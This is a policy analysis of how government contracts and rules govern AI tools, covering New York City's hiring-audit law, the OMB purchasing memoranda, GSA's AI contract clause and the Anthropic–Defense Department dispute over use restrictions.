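New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, offers some experience with compulsory AI audits. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. It covers city agencies as employers but places no duties on vendors, so it is only an indirect test of the 2021 proposal. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within a year before its use, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

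For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered by the law, which applies only if the tool's output carries enough weight in the decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

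The audits that employers did publish had serious flaws. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed 116 of them in *Auditing the Audits*. The main figure in each is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

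Missing data can make this figure almost meaningless. Suppose that another 50 applicants did not give their sex and that all of them were women. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. They admit that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the others, 28 percent of the ratios would fall below 0.8.

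Some auditors tested tools on artificial data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included little or none of its own hiring data. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. They knew of no enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller later examined the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. Enforcement may now improve, since the DCWP accepted most of the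 recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has also gained funding, staff and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement.

A government contract could avoid several of these problems. The agency knows it has bought the tool, so nobody has to guess whether an audit is due. Employers and their auditors typically cannot inspect a vendor's system or training data directly, but an agency can make access a condition of the purchase. It can also require the auditor to use the agency's own cases and report how many have missing data, and decide in advance what result counts as a failure.

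The Comptroller's findings are more troubling for Coglianese and Lampmann, because a public office had the audits and apparently missed most of the defects. An agency that receives a report every year could easily miss them too, particularly if it is pleased with the tool and does not want to find fault with it. A second public body, such as a state comptroller, could recheck a sample of the reports.

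Coglianese has not changed his basic view of audits since 2021. In a January 2024 essay, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he called for management-based regulation of AI. He and Crum argue in their 2025 paper that "auditing of some sort" is necessary to stop firms from complying only superficially. The main change is that the 2025 paper has a regulator impose the duties on firms that develop or use AI, whereas the 2021 article has a government buyer impose them on its vendor.

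To decide how strict the duties should be, Coglianese and Crum suggest asking what the worst outcome of using the tool could be and whether a person doing the same task would need regulating. Tools with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the firm's plan. A procurement officer could use the same questions to decide which purchases justify the cost of an annual audit.

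### Privacy and security terms

Government AI tools often need large databases of personal information, which attract attackers. Coglianese and Lampmann mention a breach at a US Customs and Border Protection subcontractor that exposed facial-recognition data. They propose the duties below but no penalties, so the last column gives only examples of what a contract might add.

| Vendor's duty | When it applies | Possible consequence of failure |
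|---|---|---|
| Maintain reasonable security and open equipment and data to checks | Routinely | A deadline for repairs, then loss of access to agency data |
| Notify the agency of a breach and help it respond | After a breach | The vendor pays the agency's costs |
| Let the agency inspect proprietary information, including source code | After suspected or actual unauthorized access | The agency suspends the tool |
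| Keep no personal data for other business purposes, even after removing identities | During and after the project | Compulsory deletion and damages |
| Program no unnecessary forecasts of people's characteristics | During design and use | The vendor removes the feature at its own expense |

After an intrusion, an agency could inspect the source code to see whether the attacker had altered the tool, but only if it has an unaltered copy for comparison. The contract should therefore require the vendor to store a dated copy of each version where an intruder could not reach it.

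Even with the ban on keeping data, a vendor could delete every record but keep a model trained on them and sell that model to other clients. If the agency objects to that, the contract needs to cover the trained model as well. Deletion can also destroy evidence that someone might later need to challenge a decision, so the vendor should return the records to the agency before deleting its own copies.

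The ban on unnecessary forecasts responds to cases like one in which a company used purchase histories to work out which customers were pregnant, then sent them maternity advertisements. A contract would have to define "unnecessary" carefully, because an auditor with missing demographic data, as in New York, might want to estimate applicants' race or sex to test for bias. The contract could allow such estimates for audits and forbid their use in decisions about individuals. Even then, a tool can discriminate without forecasting anyone's race. Coglianese and Crum note that it may learn from factors that correlate with race, such as zip codes.

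### Public participation and Boston's school buses

Like Mulligan and Bamberger, Coglianese and Lampmann think data scientists alone should not settle a tool's trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and equity. The contract would therefore require the vendor to cooperate when the agency consults the public. One method is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed design choice and invites responses before deciding. Another is a citizens' jury, a randomly selected, representative group that discusses the issue with technologists and policymakers. The jury's recommendations need not be binding. Coglianese and Lampmann concede that any such process depends on an informed and interested public.

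Coglianese and Lampmann give the example of Boston, which faced a major public backlash after using AI to reorganize its school bus schedules. In their view, the new schedules did not sufficiently reflect what parents and students valued. They say the city should have held listening sessions or focus groups, and that its contract should have required the technologists to help organize them or at least attend.

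The technologists' presence could have mattered because they could have turned complaints into changes to the algorithm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a scheduling tool minimizes this sum:

total = cost of buses + w × number of families whose school day moves by over an hour

If w is zero, the tool ignores disruption to families, however many of them object. A contract could require the developers to produce schedules for several values of w and present them at public meetings before the city chooses one. Parents could then see how much money each schedule would save and how many families it would disrupt. They might also point out something important that the formula omits, such as whether younger children would have to travel in the dark.

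A clause like this would have bound the developers, but only the city could have decided to hold the meetings and act on what it heard. Some families would probably have disliked any schedule that saved money. The contract price would also have needed to cover a few rounds of redesign, or the city might have had to pay extra each time it wanted to act on the public's advice.

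## Federal rules for buying AI compared with the article's proposals

Before the article appeared, Coglianese advised the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in administrative procedure, on its 2020 statement about agencies' use of AI. The article cites that statement, but this connection does not show that the article influenced the later federal rules. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies use and buy AI, issued detailed purchasing rules, Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, traced them to a statute, an executive order and an earlier OMB memorandum. The article and the rules may resemble each other only because any careful buyer of AI would want similar things.

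### OMB's purchasing rules

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for federal use of AI, including accuracy, regular monitoring and accountability, but did not prescribe contract terms. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 came closer by directing OMB to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights and specify who owns and secures the data.

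OMB responded with Young's memorandum, M-24-18. It covered AI that agencies bought, with exceptions for intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. A word processor would probably lose the exception if the vendor customised it for the agency or if staff used it mainly for its AI. The memorandum therefore clearly covered the custom tools that Coglianese and Lampmann had in mind. It bound only agencies, so vendors had new duties only if an agency wrote them into a contract.

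The strictest rules concerned AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts for such AI into line with OMB's risk rules, which required an impact assessment, real-world testing and continued monitoring. To comply, agencies needed contracts that gave them the vendor's documentation and enough access to run the tests. M-24-18 also directed agencies to address data ownership and rights, and to avoid lock-in, where an agency cannot easily leave its vendor, for example by requiring open data formats that other systems could read.

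For most other AI, M-24-18 was due to apply to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, 180 days after its publication. OMB replaced it on April 3, so the general rules were in force for eleven days, too short a time to learn how well they worked.

The replacement, M-25-22, kept much of the earlier approach. It applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. They must also address intellectual property and allow the agency to keep testing and monitoring the tool. To limit lock-in, agencies should seek portable data and models, clear pricing and help with moving to another vendor. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which is roughly AI that largely determines decisions seriously affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies should also favor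 American AI.

Both memoranda leave most of the wording to the agency, as Coglianese and Lampmann recommend. The memoranda also make the agency responsible for the impact assessment, whereas under the article's proposal, the vendor writes the impact statement.

### The order on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order that restricts federal purchases of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its "unbiased AI principles" require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to put the principles into contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as a model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of its capabilities and limits. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, where practicable.

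"Bias" in this order mostly means political slant. Coglianese and Lampmann were more concerned with tools that treat groups of people unfairly, and a test for one kind of bias can miss the other. A model could answer every political question neutrally and still make more errors when summarising the disability files of people who write poor English.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies order from approved vendors. In March 2026 it proposed a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for those contracts.

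The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". On request, a vendor would have had to supply documents about how its system made decisions, its known biases and its testing methods, but only "existing commercial documentation". A vendor that had never compared error rates for rural and urban claimants might have had nothing to hand over. The government could not have disclosed the vendor's confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements". It would also have received a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

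GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA soon postponed the clause and gave the public more time to comment. On June 17, GSA published a second draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this draft applied only where a language model processed government data and limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract. The draft also exempted vendors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets.

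That exception gave vendors more protection than Coglianese and Lampmann propose, because it covered all trade secrets and did not require vendors to waive that protection for information about a tool's fairness. A bad test result might count as a trade secret, so a vendor could have cited the exception to withhold a tool's accuracy figures even from the agency.

The exception probably survived in the final clause, but the evidence is inconclusive. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes since June and does not mention the exception's removal. GSA also widened the definition of the vendor's "Background Data" to cover more proprietary material, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

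GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, an authorised departure from acquisition regulations that officers can use before formal rulemaking. It added the clause to memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which was begun in January for a different purpose, to carry out an order on simplifying procurement. Officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update of the Schedule contracts on November 6. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

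The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the model receives or produces government data. These are mostly the general-purpose products that Coglianese and Lampmann set aside. The clause would not cover a fraud-scoring tool like the one in the invented example, even if a federal agency bought it, unless the tool contained a language model. It also would not cover software like EVAAS or COMPAS. Federal purchases of such tools depend on M-25-22 and whatever terms the agency negotiates.

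| Issue | 2021 article | M-24-18 | M-25-22 | Final GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Custom tools | Most AI, with stricter rules for rights and safety | Most AI, with stricter rules for high-impact uses | Language models that handle government data |
| Information from the vendor | Purpose, validation results, proof of intended use | What the agency needs to manage risk | What the agency needs to manage risk | Documentation on request |
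| Who receives it | Agency, courts and partly the public | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Testing | Audits once or twice a year by the agency or a third party | Agency tests and monitors | Agency tests and monitors | Government may run automated tests |
| Data | Vendor keeps no personal data for other purposes | Contract settles ownership and rights | No commercial training without consent | Vendor deletes data and fine-tuned models at the end |
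| Changing models or vendors | Not a main issue | Avoid lock-in | Portability and help with moving | Reasonable efforts to provide early access to a replacement model |
| Penalty for failure | Not specified | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Suspension at any time; capped liability |

### Disclosure to the agency and to the public

The federal rules mainly give information to the agency buying the AI. Coglianese and Lampmann also want some of it to reach affected people and judges. A document that the agency cannot release is of little use to someone who loses a benefit.

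A confidentiality promise like the one in the March draft could even reduce the information available to the public, because it would help a vendor's information qualify for withholding under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The draft's exception for legal requirements would not have helped much, because the Act would often not have required release once the government made the promise. GSA could avoid this by stating in the clause that agencies will publish error rates for each use.

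The results of the government's own tests are a more promising source of information. Exemption 4 should not ordinarily cover scores the agency produced itself, although other exemptions might. Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and did not have to reveal them. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a vendor that knew them could train its model to pass, but that reason does not justify withholding the scores.

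The final clause does give agencies a better record of what a model did. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a vendor must provide a summary of the model's intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the system records them. The summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it could still help someone contest a decision. If it shows that the model retrieved another claimant's file, the claimant could see the mistake without understanding the model's reasoning, but would first have to get the summary from the agency.

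### Government tests and independent audits

Under the final clause, the government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It may test the system its staff use, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the means. This is in some ways better than an audit based on the vendor's paperwork, because an agency could give the model past cases with known answers and measure how often it errs.

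But the government is not required to use its right to test, while Coglianese and Lampmann want audits on a regular schedule. An automated test also checks only the model's answers. An auditor working from an impact statement could ask whether caseworkers read the files behind the model's summaries, or whether the vendor carried out the checks it promised. Some of the most serious failures are likely to involve lapses like these.

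Who does the testing also matters. A satisfied agency may overlook faults, and an administration that dislikes a vendor may look too hard for them. An independent auditor would reduce both risks, but only if the contract protected the auditor from pressure by both the agency and the vendor.

The clause also covers model updates, which the 2021 article mostly did not address. Before replacing a model, a vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is minor. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the retirement date, the vendor need only notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide access as soon as the replacement is available. The vendor must also report a material decline in performance or safeguards within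 seven days of identifying it, by which time the agency may already have used the weakened model in real cases.

An agency that finds a serious fault can suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. Will reports that if the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the affected order's value. The clause is stronger than the article's proposals on this point.

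### One clause for many uses

GSA's clause lacks some of the tailoring that Coglianese, Lampmann and their reviewer Scholz valued. The same text applies to a chatbot that drafts emails and one that summarises asylum claims, although mistakes in asylum summaries are far more serious.

In return, an individual officer has much less to negotiate. The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed often had to accept such terms unchanged. Many vendors that wouldn't rewrite their terms for one office would do so to stay on the Schedule. A standard clause also means that officers who know little about AI don't have to work out what to ask for.

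The March draft suggested a sensible compromise in which the parties to an individual order could change its terms on data rights, privacy, portability and model updates, but could not waive its terms on documentation and government testing. An agency buying a model for asylum work could add to this minimum by specifying which cases, groups and error rates matter.

The clause has gone through a kind of trial and error. GSA revised it twice after public comments, and it can revise a deviation again more easily than a regulation. So far GSA has learned from comments, because agencies have had little time to use the clause. Those comments come mostly from organisations with the staff to write them, and people affected by a model's errors seldom comment.

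### Reactions to the clause

Vendors disagreed about how much the June draft had improved. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the protection of vendors' intellectual property, but asked GSA to clarify the scope and phase in the requirements. It also objected that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not realistically take on the duties the draft passed down to them. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections. One objection was that the rule might exclude open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

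GSA accepted some of this criticism. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it relaxes the foreign-control rules for fully open models and open-source components. Open-weight models do not get the same relief. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw "many improvements" but said parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

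Civil-society groups were mainly concerned about the "unbiased AI principles". Four of them, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to GSA to object. The final clause drops most of that language and calls for "reasonable efforts" by vendors toward accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this left much less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

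McSherry's objection seems right as a matter of contract drafting. A vendor can plan for a test of whether error rates differ between groups, because both sides can define the groups and count the errors, but it cannot easily plan for a standard that might change with the administration. Tillipman, who greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah", called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

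### Anthropic and the limits on use

Coglianese and Lampmann discuss contracts in which the government holds a vendor to public standards. A 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showed that the government can also use its buying power against standards that a vendor sets for itself. Anthropic prohibited the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

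The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA's March draft followed this "very public breakup". Besides the broad licence, the draft provided that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor would not have had to retrain its model, but it could not have used its usage policy to refuse a lawful request.

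There is a reasonable case for the government's position. Mulligan and Bamberger complain that agencies let vendors make policy decisions, and a company that lists forbidden uses is also making policy without being elected to do so. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. Laws written when surveillance needed many human analysts may not forbid what AI now makes easy. A vendor's refusal might then be one of the few restraints left, and the people under surveillance have no part in the negotiation.

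The article's terms would do little about this. Nearly all of them bind the vendor, and an agency that wants fewer limits is unlikely to impose new ones on itself. Its proposals for public consultation would help only if the agency chose to consult, which it probably would not do for military or intelligence work. M-24-18 did not cover national security systems, and M-25-22 does not either. GSA narrowed the licence in its June draft, but the Defense Department negotiates many of its own AI contracts and can still ask for the broader licence.
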